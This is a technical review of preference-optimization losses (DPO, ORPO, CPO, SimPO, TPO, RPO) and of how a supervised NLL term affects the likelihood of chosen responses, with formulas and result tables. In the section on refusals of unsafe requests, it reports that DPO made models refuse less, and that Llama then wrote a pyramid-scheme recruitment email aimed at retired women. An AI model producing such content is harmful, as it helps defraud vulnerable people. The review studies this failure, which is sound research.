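The relative weight changes during training mainly when the rejected response becomes less likely. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a $p_w$ of 0.37, the weight rises from 12.6 to 30 when the rejected response's log-probability falls from −1 to −2 nats per token, and to about 205 at −4 nats. If instead $p_w$ rises to 0.9 and the rejected response stays at 0.37, the weight rises only to 16. This change is small because the factor $1/(1-p_w)$ increases the odds-ratio loss's gradient on a chosen response that is already likely, which offsets much of the decrease from the logistic function.

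This factor increases with the likelihood, from 1.1 at a $p$ of 0.1 to 10 at a $p$ of 0.9, although Hong and colleagues describe it as amplifying the gradient when the likelihood is low.

### The lambda ablation

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with $\lambda$ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. They published the log-probabilities as curves, so only the direction of each change is available. The last column gives the value that $\langle \nabla \log p_w, \nabla \log p_l\rangle / \|\nabla \log p_l\|^2$ must stay below for the rejected response to become less likely, using the earlier first-order condition with $p = 0.37$ and equal odds.

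| $\lambda$ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Limit for the rejected response to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell | 0.44 |

The results for rejected responses match the condition. At a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the rejected response's probability can fall only if its gradient overlaps very little with the chosen one's, which is unlikely for two answers to the same prompt. The two curves stayed close together at this setting, so training had little effect on the model's preference between the responses. The paper's main Mistral model was nonetheless trained with this value.

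The fall in the likelihood of chosen responses at a $\lambda$ of 1.0 is harder to explain. Under the same assumptions, it would happen only if the rejected response's gradient were more than 2.26 times as long as the chosen one's. Some pairs may meet that condition, but other pairs in the batch or AdamW's rescaling could also have caused the fall. Whatever the cause, a built-in supervised term does not guarantee that chosen responses won't become less likely.

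Hong and colleagues got a different result in another run with a $\lambda$ of 1.0, which trained OPT-350M on Anthropic's preference data. The chosen log-probabilities stayed on par with those from plain SFT while the rejected ones fell. The model and the dataset both differ from the Mistral run, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

In the Mistral ablation, Hong and colleagues also compared MT-Bench scores for the lowest and highest values of $\lambda$. The model trained with the highest value, 1.0, did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, and better on science, humanities and role-play. They suggest that a high $\lambda$ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses, which is hard to reconcile with their curves, where the chosen responses became less likely at this setting. This loss of likelihood could explain the weaker mathematics, since few alternatives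 to a correct solution are also correct. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories, so differences within a category are weak evidence.

### ORPO in TRL

TRL's ORPO trainer calls $\lambda$ `beta` and sets it to 0.1 by default. The name, the default and the treatment of prompt tokens described below are unconfirmed.

The name makes it easy to confuse ORPO's $\lambda$ with DPO's $\beta$. Raising either one lowers the supervised term's initial relative weight, but $\beta$ also appears inside the logistic function, so it affects how quickly the preference loss shrinks as the two responses separate. ORPO's $\lambda$ is outside that function and only scales the preference loss. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a value tuned for DPO to work in ORPO.

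The trainer appears to compute the supervised loss over both the prompt and the chosen response, while the odds-ratio loss covers only the two responses. If so, the model would also learn to reproduce prompts, and the supervised loss would be averaged over more tokens, which would give the response less weight. The next table assumes a 200-token chosen response, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a batch of one pair.

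| Prompt length | Share of tokens in the response | Relative weight on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt excluded | 100% | 12.6 |
| 300 tokens | 40% | 5.0 |
| 1,800 tokens | 10% | 1.3 |

With the longest prompt, the balance between the supervised and preference terms on the response is the same as with a $\lambda$ of 1.0 and no prompt tokens in the loss. Users who train on long documents or conversations would need a lower `beta` to restore the balance in the ORPO formula.

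To check whether an installed version computes the NLL over only the response, a user can process a single pair and compare the logged NLL with the chosen response's average log-probability. If it does, the two values have the same size and opposite signs. If the trainer logs a summed log-probability, the user first has to divide it by the number of response tokens.

### CPO

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, removed DPO's reference model, which halves the memory and computation needed to run the models, and added an NLL term:

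$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The preference part of CPO is DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. Xu and colleagues prove that this loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss with an ideal reference model that always produces the chosen translation. DPO normally uses an SFT model as its reference, so the theorem does not show that CPO approximates DPO in ordinary use.

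The NLL term in Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) comes from a constraint that keeps the trained model close to an ideal model. The paper turns this constraint into a penalty and sets its coefficient to 1, a value that does not follow from the derivation. If the ideal model always produces the chosen translation, the penalty is exactly that translation's NLL.

*RainbowPO*, a 2024 framework for comparing preference losses, groups ORPO with CPO because both drop the reference model and include an SFT loss. However, ORPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, while CPO's preference loss sums them. CPO has no reference model to offset differences in length, so a pair can start with a large margin simply because one response is longer. The next table shows the effect for a 200-token chosen response, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an average log-probability of −1 nat per token in both responses.

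| Length of rejected response | Initial margin | Relative weight, averaged NLL | Relative weight, summed NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens | −5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 200 tokens | 0 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 250 tokens | 5 | 7.5 | 1,494 |

A rejected response that is 50 tokens longer than the chosen one already has a low likelihood, so the preference loss has almost no gradient and the supervised term dominates. If the rejected response is 50 tokens shorter, the preference loss has nearly its full gradient. The same `cpo_alpha`, TRL's name for CPO's supervised weight, can therefore have very different effects on different pairs in one dataset. In DPO, by contrast, every pair starts with the relative weight in the middle row. Xu and colleagues designed CPO for translation, where the problem should be smaller because translations of the same sentence usually have similar lengths.

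### CPO's test of the supervised term

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and trained only about 12 million added parameters for one epoch. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and excluded the prompt from the loss. For each source sentence, two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated three translations, which came from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. The highest-rated translation became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one.

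The table gives average scores from the two scoring models. "NLL only" means SFT on the chosen translations.

| Training | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| NLL only | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO + NLL | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
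| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

The comparison of DPO with and without the NLL term is the clearest test, because nothing else in the loss changes. For translation from English, adding the term raised the KIWI-XXL score by 2.67 points. By the thresholds Xu and colleagues use, a difference of 1.24 points on this metric agrees with human judgement about 80% of the time. Supervised training alone can't explain the improvement, because neither NLL nor DPO improved on the starting model in this direction unless they were combined.

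Xu and colleagues also trained with CPO's preference loss alone and found that removing either the preference loss or the NLL term reduced performance. Their ablation compares NLL weights of 1 and 0, so it does not establish that 1 is the best weight.

The same scoring models selected the training data and evaluated the results, which could favour any method that fits the data well. Xu and colleagues also had human raters score 400 Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 for the original model to 5.16 after CPO. The raters didn't compare versions with and without the NLL term, so the evidence for the term comes only from automatic scores.

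The CPO formula sums the NLL over tokens, whereas TRL's CPO trainer averages it and sets `cpo_alpha` to 1.0 by default. Both details about TRL are unconfirmed. For a 40-token translation and a pair with equal likelihoods, a weight of 1 gives the NLL an initial relative weight of 20 if it is summed and 0.5 if it is averaged. Copying the formula's weight into TRL would therefore make the preference term outweigh the NLL at the start of training in this example.

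### SimPO and CPO-SimPO

SimPO has no built-in supervised term, although its developers tested adding one. It runs in the same TRL trainer as CPO, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* tells users to set `loss_type` to "simpo" and `cpo_alpha` to 0.0. If `cpo_alpha` defaults to 1.0, a user who changes only the loss type trains with SimPO plus a supervised term and may report the result as SimPO.

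That combination has its own name, CPO-SimPO, and users select it by giving `cpo_alpha` a value above zero. With an NLL averaged over each response, its relative weight is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\left(1 + e^{\,m-\gamma}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is `cpo_alpha`, $\gamma$ is SimPO's target margin and $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two average log-probabilities. With a `cpo_alpha` of 1, a $\gamma$ of 1 and equal average log-probabilities, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 10 lowers the relative weight from the 0.68 given earlier to 0.14. Since length cancels out, a given `cpo_alpha` has a more consistent effect across pairs than it does in CPO.

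Hugging Face describes CPO-SimPO as more stable and better performing. A version of Meta's Llama 3 trained with it is available as *Llama 3 Instruct 8B CPO SimPO*.

### Triple Preference Optimization

Triple Preference Optimization (TPO) uses three responses to each prompt and applies the NLL to the best of them. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, call this the gold response, $y_g$, and combine its NLL with CPO's preference loss on the other two:

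$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)$$

If the gold and chosen responses are the same, this is CPO with a supervised weight of $\alpha$. If they differ, the supervised term has no direct coefficient on the chosen response and affects it only through what the two responses share. In the notation of the earlier gradient analysis, with $g_g$ for the gradient of the gold response's log-probability, one small step changes the chosen response by

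$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\left[a\,\|g_w\|^2 - a\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle + b\,\langle g_w, g_g\rangle\right]$$

The supervised term raises the likelihood of the gold response. This helps keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, to the extent that raising the gold response's likelihood also raises the chosen one's. It can raise the rejected response's likelihood in the same way.

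Saeidi and colleagues report that the likelihood of chosen responses fell during CPO training despite the NLL term. They call this problem "optimization conflict" and give it as the reason for adding the third response. Yuan and colleagues, however, saw the chosen log-probability rise under CPO with a supervised weight of 1. The two studies used different models and data, and whether the NLL is summed or averaged could also reverse the result.

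In their main experiments, Saeidi and colleagues trained Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, choosing the gold, chosen and rejected responses from four answers that GPT-4 had scored. With 10,000 prompts, TPO scored 52.2% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, compared with 36.7% for DPO, 36.2% for ORPO and 32.8% for CPO.

Much of that gap may come from the training schedule. TPO trained the pretrained model in one stage, while the other methods started from a model already fine-tuned on the gold responses. That fine-tuned model scored 27.7%. When the SFT stage before DPO used 20,000 gold responses instead of 10,000, DPO's score rose to 49.8%, close to TPO's.

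A second set of experiments began with an instruction-tuned model that scored 68.7% on GSM8K. TPO raised the score to between 77.2% and 78.2%, depending on which response was used as the chosen one. Published models trained with CPO and DPO scored 67.8% and 54.5%. This comparison avoids the problem of the weak SFT stage, but Saeidi and colleagues trained only the TPO models, so other training settings may also have differed.

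They also swapped the chosen and rejected labels in every pair and left the gold responses unchanged. DPO's scores on GSM8K and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions, fell to zero, while TPO lost some performance but remained usable. With every pair reversed, only the gold term in the loss still favours good answers, so it must account for much of the performance TPO retained.

Saeidi and colleagues also propose TPO-L, which averages the log-probabilities in the preference loss over tokens and adds a target margin. Its published formula still sums the gold response's NLL over tokens, so the supervised term is far stronger at a given $\alpha$ than if the formula averaged the NLL too.

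## Measured effects on the likelihood of chosen responses

With enough weight, the supervised term stops the likelihood of chosen responses from falling. In experiments on mathematics problems and on refusals of unsafe requests, researchers trained language models with DPO on the same pairs with and without the term. They measured the likelihood of chosen responses on the training pairs, where it fell without the term and rose with it. But in the refusal experiments, some models whose chosen responses became less likely refused unsafe requests more often than models whose chosen responses became more likely.

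### Mathematics and science questions

The loss behind TRL's `rpo_alpha` comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues had tried the same combination of DPO and NLL on translation a few months earlier, but reported only its translation quality.

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70b-chat. For each training problem in GSM8K, they sampled 30 step-by-step solutions and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They added the human-written solution to the correct set so that it was never empty. They formed ten pairs per problem by going through the correct and incorrect sets in parallel, returning to the start of a set when it ran out. If the model never solved a problem, the human solution was the chosen response in all ten pairs. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

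The NLL was averaged over the tokens of each chosen response and given a weight of 1, and $\beta$ was 0.1. Training ran for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about one and a half passes through the data.

Under DPO alone, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training. It fell further when the model had first been fine-tuned on those solutions, as expected from Rafailov and colleagues' argument about the SFT stage. With the NLL term, it rose whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned. The log-probability gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in all four runs.

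Supervised training alone raised the likelihood of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones. DPO with the NLL term raised the likelihood of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones. Under the earlier gradient condition, both can happen only within a limited range of relative weights. At the start of training, the NLL term's gradient on a 200-token solution is about a tenth of DPO's, which was evidently enough to reach that range.

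On ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems), by contrast, the chosen log-probabilities barely rose under DPO alone but rose noticeably with the NLL term. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| NLL only, on chosen responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
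| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| NLL only, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO + NLL | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the combined loss scored 11.3 points higher than DPO and 7.9 higher than supervised training. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO did not give the same benefit, so the NLL term has to be active during preference training. On MATH, supervised training alone scored within a point of the combined loss. On ARC-Challenge, the combined loss beat DPO by two points, which is a small margin for a test of 1,172 questions.

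Pang and colleagues suggest that the rise in chosen likelihood may help explain the better accuracy. It can't be the whole explanation, because on MATH, DPO alone did not change accuracy even though it did not make the chosen solutions less likely.

Most of these responses came from the model being trained, so they were fairly probable from the start. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the NLL term is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere, such as other models.

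### Refusals of unsafe requests

Razin and colleagues tested the supervised term in the safety experiment in which DPO made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often. DPO also lowered the refusal rate of the smaller Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Since both models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. The training set had about 370 pairs, so one epoch with a batch size of 32 took about 12 updates.

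Razin and colleagues tried supervised weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. The next table shows the average change in the summed log-probability of the chosen responses, in nats, with the standard deviation over three runs. IPO is the squared-error preference loss described earlier.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
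|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 |
| DPO + supervised term | +20.2 ± 2.4 | +28.6 ± 0.3 |
| IPO | −73.4 ± 11.5 | −65.9 ± 18.5 |
| IPO + supervised term | +10.1 ± 3.7 | +20.3 ± 3.1 |

The supervised term reversed the fall in all four comparisons. It also prevented the drop in refusal rates under DPO.

The theoretical part of the paper uses a summed NLL, but it is unclear whether the training code does too. If it does, the DPO runs had initial relative weights of 2 for Llama and 20 for Gemma. If the code instead averages the NLL, the weights for a 50-token refusal would be 0.04 and 0.4. A term with 4% of DPO's weight seems too weak to turn a drop of 48 nats into a gain of 29 in a dozen updates, so the code more likely uses a sum, at least for Llama.

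With IPO, Razin and colleagues had to search much larger weights and chose 1,000 for both models. This is far larger than 0.1, but IPO's own gradient is also large. At their $\beta$ of 0.01, its initial coefficient is 100 if the loss uses summed log-probabilities. A summed NLL with a weight of 1,000 then has a relative weight of 10, which is between the values for the two DPO runs.

### Choosing pairs instead of adding a term

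Razin and colleagues compared the supervised term with removing the pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. They identified these pairs with the embedding-based score mentioned earlier, which they call centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the embeddings that the model produces while reading the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected response:

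$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES formula closely resembles the earlier condition for DPO to lower the chosen response's likelihood, $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_w\|^2 > 0$, but it uses embeddings in place of gradients, so computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the dataset. Filtering therefore removes the pairs most likely to satisfy this inequality, while a supervised term makes the inequality harder to satisfy.

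Plain DPO, without any supervised term, raised the likelihood of the chosen responses when Razin and colleagues trained models only on groups of 512 low-scoring pairs from UltraFeedback. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Inner products between embeddings are almost always positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

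The safety experiment kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores, or about 18 pairs. It also included training on "gold" pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, using responses from a range of other models that human raters had labelled.

| DPO training data | Supervised term | Change in chosen, Gemma | Change in chosen, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | No | −59.2 | −48.1 |
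| All pairs | Yes | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | No | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| Gold pairs | No | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen refusals still became much less likely. The paper reports these changes in likelihood "over the training sets", which for the filtered runs could mean either the remaining pairs or the whole original set, but refusals became more common despite the lower likelihood in either case.

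In the gold runs, the responses came from other models and clearly differed, and the chosen ones gained likelihood without a supervised term. This result is relevant to the doubt that Pang and colleagues raised. The gold runs also used a lower learning rate, so the pairs may not explain the whole difference from the other runs.

Filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. This dataset was an extreme case because so many of its pairs contained two refusals. A developer with a more varied dataset might not need to remove as much, while one with scarce data may prefer a supervised term, which uses every pair.

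### Falls concentrated in a few tokens

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, looked at which tokens lose likelihood. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and compared each token's log-probability with its value under the reference model. Most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats. The largest drop in each response was typically around 10 nats, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely.

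A few such tokens can account for much of the fall in a response's summed log-probability, but they are harder to see in the per-token average. If one token in a 200-token response loses 10 nats and the others don't change, the average falls by only 0.05. Im and colleagues see this concentration as a reason DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the likelihood of the chosen responses, since most tokens in each response remain about as likely as before.

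Their remedy is a penalty on the pair, not an NLL term. With $p$ for the token-averaged likelihood used in ORPO, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda \left( \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w) + p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the sum for the two responses is the same as under the reference model. If the sum has fallen, the penalty pushes the likelihood of both responses up, and if it has risen, it pushes both down. An NLL term acts only on the chosen response and always pushes its likelihood up.

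If the sum stays exactly at its reference value, the chosen response can gain on the rejected one only by becoming more likely. Suppose both start at an average of −1 nat per token, so each $p$ is 0.37. The chosen response could rise to 0.50 and the rejected one fall to 0.24 without penalty.

Im and colleagues describe the penalty as conserving the pair's total probability, but this isn't literally true of whole responses. In the example, the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response would rise from −200 to about −140 nats, so the pair's total probability would increase enormously while the penalty stayed at zero.

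N-DPO, which adds this penalty to DPO, kept the chosen responses at roughly their original likelihood throughout training. The largest drop in token likelihood within each response was also much smaller, while the overall distribution of token changes stayed about the same. N-DPO also divides DPO's log-ratios by response length, so the penalty may not be responsible for the whole effect. Adding the penalty to SimPO left the likelihoods of chosen responses similar and lowered those of rejected responses further.

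An NLL term should also act most strongly on the tokens that have lost the most probability. Its gradient on the model's raw score for a token is proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and almost 1 for a token with a probability near zero. The published likelihood curves don't include DPO with a supervised term, so they can't confirm this effect.

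Im and colleagues trained such a model as a baseline and measured how often each model's length-normalized reward was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one on UltraFeedback's evaluation pairs. They chose each method's settings by its score on the first version of AlpacaEval. The last three columns give win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Model | Ranking accuracy, DPO | Ranking accuracy, DPO + SFT | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, DPO + SFT | Win rate, N-DPO |
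|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80.7% | 53.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.7% | 37.7% | 21.7% | 4.1% | 25.0% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 71.1% | 59.1% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |

The supervised term lowered the ranking accuracy of all three models. Llama's accuracy was worse than chance, meaning that in most unseen pairs the rejected response had a higher per-token likelihood, relative to the reference model, than the chosen one. A supervised term that dominates training could have this effect because it doesn't directly lower the likelihood of the rejected response.

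But the baseline may be a poor example of the method. On the AlpacaEval version used to choose the settings, Llama scored 90.0% before training and 76.4% after DPO with the supervised term. A setting that left the model almost unchanged would have scored higher, so the search probably didn't cover weak enough training. The supervised models did better on some other tests. Mistral's average over seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.9 points, whereas it fell by 2.8 under DPO.

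MaPPO also avoids adding an NLL term. Instead, it uses reward scores to re-weight the rejected response (Lan, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*). Lan gives the example of a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.91, where DPO trains the model to suppress a good answer. By the gradient condition, halving the coefficient on the rejected response would protect the chosen one as much as a supervised term with a relative weight of 1.

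### A supervised term in video generation

In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) added a supervised term to DPO for video models, including one with 14 billion parameters. These models turn noise into a video over many steps. They don't assign probabilities to tokens, so the loss uses the squared error of their predictions instead. A smaller error corresponds to a higher likelihood.

The chosen response in each pair was a real video, and the rejected one was a video the model had generated from the same starting image or description. The main dataset of human activities had 4,932 pairs, and a more varied one had about 12,000.

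The DPO loss can improve while the errors on both the chosen and rejected videos grow, as long as the error on the rejected video grows faster. This is similar to how both likelihoods can fall in a language model. Du and colleagues argue that errors are more likely to grow than shrink when nothing constrains them, especially in high-dimensional outputs such as video. In their DPO runs, training often collapsed and the videos broke up into blurred grids.

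The supervised term is the squared error on the real video, multiplied by a weight $r$. Du and colleagues report that it stabilized training and limited how far the model drifted on both videos in a pair, although it acts directly only on the real one. Larger weights helped more, until $r$ reached about the size of DPO's coefficient.

Their default sets $r$ equal to that coefficient at every step. The relative weight is therefore always 1, and the supervised term weakens along with the preference term. This is surprising because Du and colleagues introduce the supervised term as a constant pull that continues after DPO's gradient has faded. Their results suggest that keeping the two terms in balance matters more for stability than keeping the supervised term constant.

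DPO was unstable and collapsed even though the real and generated videos differed clearly in quality, so clearly different pairs are not always enough to keep training stable. We can't infer from this experiment which weights would work for text, because the models and losses are so different.

### Three different outcomes

Authors may say that a method "mitigates" displacement when the chosen likelihood rises, falls more slowly, or rises only on the training pairs. In the table of evidence below, "unclear" means that the normalization in the training code is unknown.

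| Experiment | Supervised weight | Summed or averaged | Chosen response, DPO alone | Chosen response, with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 1 | Averaged | Fell | Rose |
| Pang and colleagues, ARC and MATH | 1 | Averaged | Barely rose | Rose |
| Razin and colleagues, Gemma | 1 | Unclear | −59.2 nats | +20.2 nats |
| Razin and colleagues, Llama | 0.1 | Unclear | −48.1 nats | +28.6 nats |
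| Im and colleagues, Llama | None (penalty on the pair) | Does not apply | Fell | Stayed about level |
| Du and colleagues, video | Equal to DPO's coefficient | Squared error | Error grew | Drift was limited |

Developers need a control run without the term to tell whether it slowed a fall in the chosen log-probability. If the log-probability ends 28 nats below its starting value, the term may have failed, or it may have reduced the fall from 48 nats. On ARC and MATH, a developer who trained only with the NLL term would have seen a rise and might have wrongly concluded that the term had prevented a fall.

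The supervised term acts directly on the chosen responses in the training data, so raising their likelihood may not raise the likelihood of unseen chosen responses. An unseen response becomes more likely only to the extent that it resembles the chosen responses in training, and it may also resemble the rejected ones, which DPO makes less likely. Razin and colleagues define displacement by the average over the training pairs, so a model that had memorized the chosen responses would show no displacement under their definition. In a 100-epoch run by Cho and colleagues, memorization went far enough that the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%.

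The experiments on mathematics and refusals were much shorter, so memorization is a less likely explanation. In the refusal experiment, each pair appeared in only one of about a dozen updates. Some of the rise in the likelihood of its chosen response probably came from updates on other pairs, since refusals tend to use similar wording. If so, unseen refusals should also have become more likely.

A direct test is to hold out some pairs from training and measure the log-probability of their chosen responses before and after. If it rises for the training pairs but falls for the held-out pairs, the supervised term has prevented a drop only for the training responses. The ranking accuracy that Im and colleagues measured on evaluation pairs can't replace this test, because the same accuracy is possible whether both likelihoods in a pair rose or fell.

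### Where the rest of the probability goes

Even a rise in the likelihood of chosen responses on unseen pairs doesn't determine what the model will write. Training logs record the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which together make up a tiny share of the total. A response with a probability of $e^{-200}$ that gains 28.6 nats still has a probability of only about $e^{-171}$. Nearly all of the probability belongs to other responses both before and after training, and the curve doesn't measure how it is divided among them.

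In the refusal experiments, the log-probability curve for chosen responses reveals little about behaviour. The log-probability of these responses fell by similar amounts in the Llama model trained on all the pairs (48.1 nats) and the Gemma model trained on the filtered pairs (45.7 nats), but refusals became much rarer in the Llama model and more common in the Gemma model. In the filtered run, much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals.

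In one preference pair from the full dataset, both responses were Llama's refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After DPO on pairs like this one, Llama wrote the email.

The tokens that gain probability can also change during training. In the earlier example of OLMo-1B learning to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90, and by step 100 the gain was split between that token and "No" with a space before it. A curve for the exact token "No" would not have shown that the model first moved towards the opposite answer and then back to the intended one.

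*AIPO* (2024) reports that performance improved under a variant of DPO even though the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Its final loss still adds an NLL term, because rapid changes in the model's output could be unstable.

Researchers have to look at what the model generates to find out which responses gained probability. Razin and colleagues sampled new responses to the unsafe prompts and used a judge model to count the refusals. This works when responses fall into clear categories, such as refusals and non-refusals or correct and incorrect solutions. For open-ended requests, Razin and colleagues found it difficult to describe which kinds of response gain probability and left the question to future work.

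## Measured effects on model quality, and the weights that worked

Keeping chosen responses likely does not always improve a model. In published tests, the supervised term helped most on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On open-ended chat, it produced small gains in some experiments and large losses in others. The reported weights differ by factors of hundreds, but converting them to relative weights changes which ones count as large.

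### A sweep of weights for chat

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* tests the supervised term as an alternative to the paper's own method, HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), a variant of DPO. Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on conversations and then trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, with supervised weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The table compares the best weight, 0.03, with plain DPO and HyPO. The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one.

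| Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO + supervised term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The supervised term raised the adjusted win rate by 1.8 points and left the raw one unchanged. A gain of that size could be due to chance, since *SimPO* (2024) gives a standard deviation of about one point for the raw win rates of similar models. HyPO's developers also chose the best of five weights by AlpacaEval score, which favors a weight that scored well partly by chance.

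HyPO gained more without any NLL term. It changes the DPO loss on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 nats higher than the chosen one, and training has narrowed that gap to 1 nat. With a $\beta$ of 1, DPO has already cut the pair's gradient to 12% of its maximum, because the model has improved on the reference. HyPO sets the reference model's gap to zero on such pairs, which keeps the gradient at 73%. An NLL term raises the probability of the chosen response in every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly, so it does less to fix the wrong rankings.

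The reported loss values imply an averaged NLL, as explained earlier. $\beta$ was probably 0.01, since a DPO run with that value ended with the same agreement rate of 55.9%. For a 200-token response, the initial relative weight is then 0.03 at the best setting and 0.5 at the top of the sweep, ten times the earlier estimates for this experiment, which assumed a $\beta$ of 0.1. Even so, the best setting adds only 3% to DPO's initial push on the chosen response. That is too little to reverse a fall in likelihood for most pairs, so the improvement, if it is real, probably has another cause.

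### The claim about overoptimization

Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), the method behind the weight of 0.005 in TRL's documentation, is supported by a proof in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute overoptimization to learning the reward from limited data, which makes it unreliable for responses unlike those in the dataset.

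Their remedy is to look for the model that does best under an unfavourable reward function:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward function $r$ fits the recorded preferences. The first two terms in the inner brackets compare the model's average reward with that of a baseline, for which Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses. The minimization selects a reward function that gives the model a low reward relative to the baseline while still fitting the data. It can easily lower the reward of a response that appears nowhere in the data, because this doesn't worsen the fit.

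Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. The maximization over $\pi$ then has the closed-form solution that DPO also relies on. Substituting this solution cancels the normalizing constants and reduces the penalty to the NLL of the baseline responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

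Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three possible responses and a dataset of one pair, in which $a$ is preferred to $b$.

| Response | True reward | Reference model | A possible DPO solution | RPO solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (chosen) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $b$ (rejected) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ (not in the data) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

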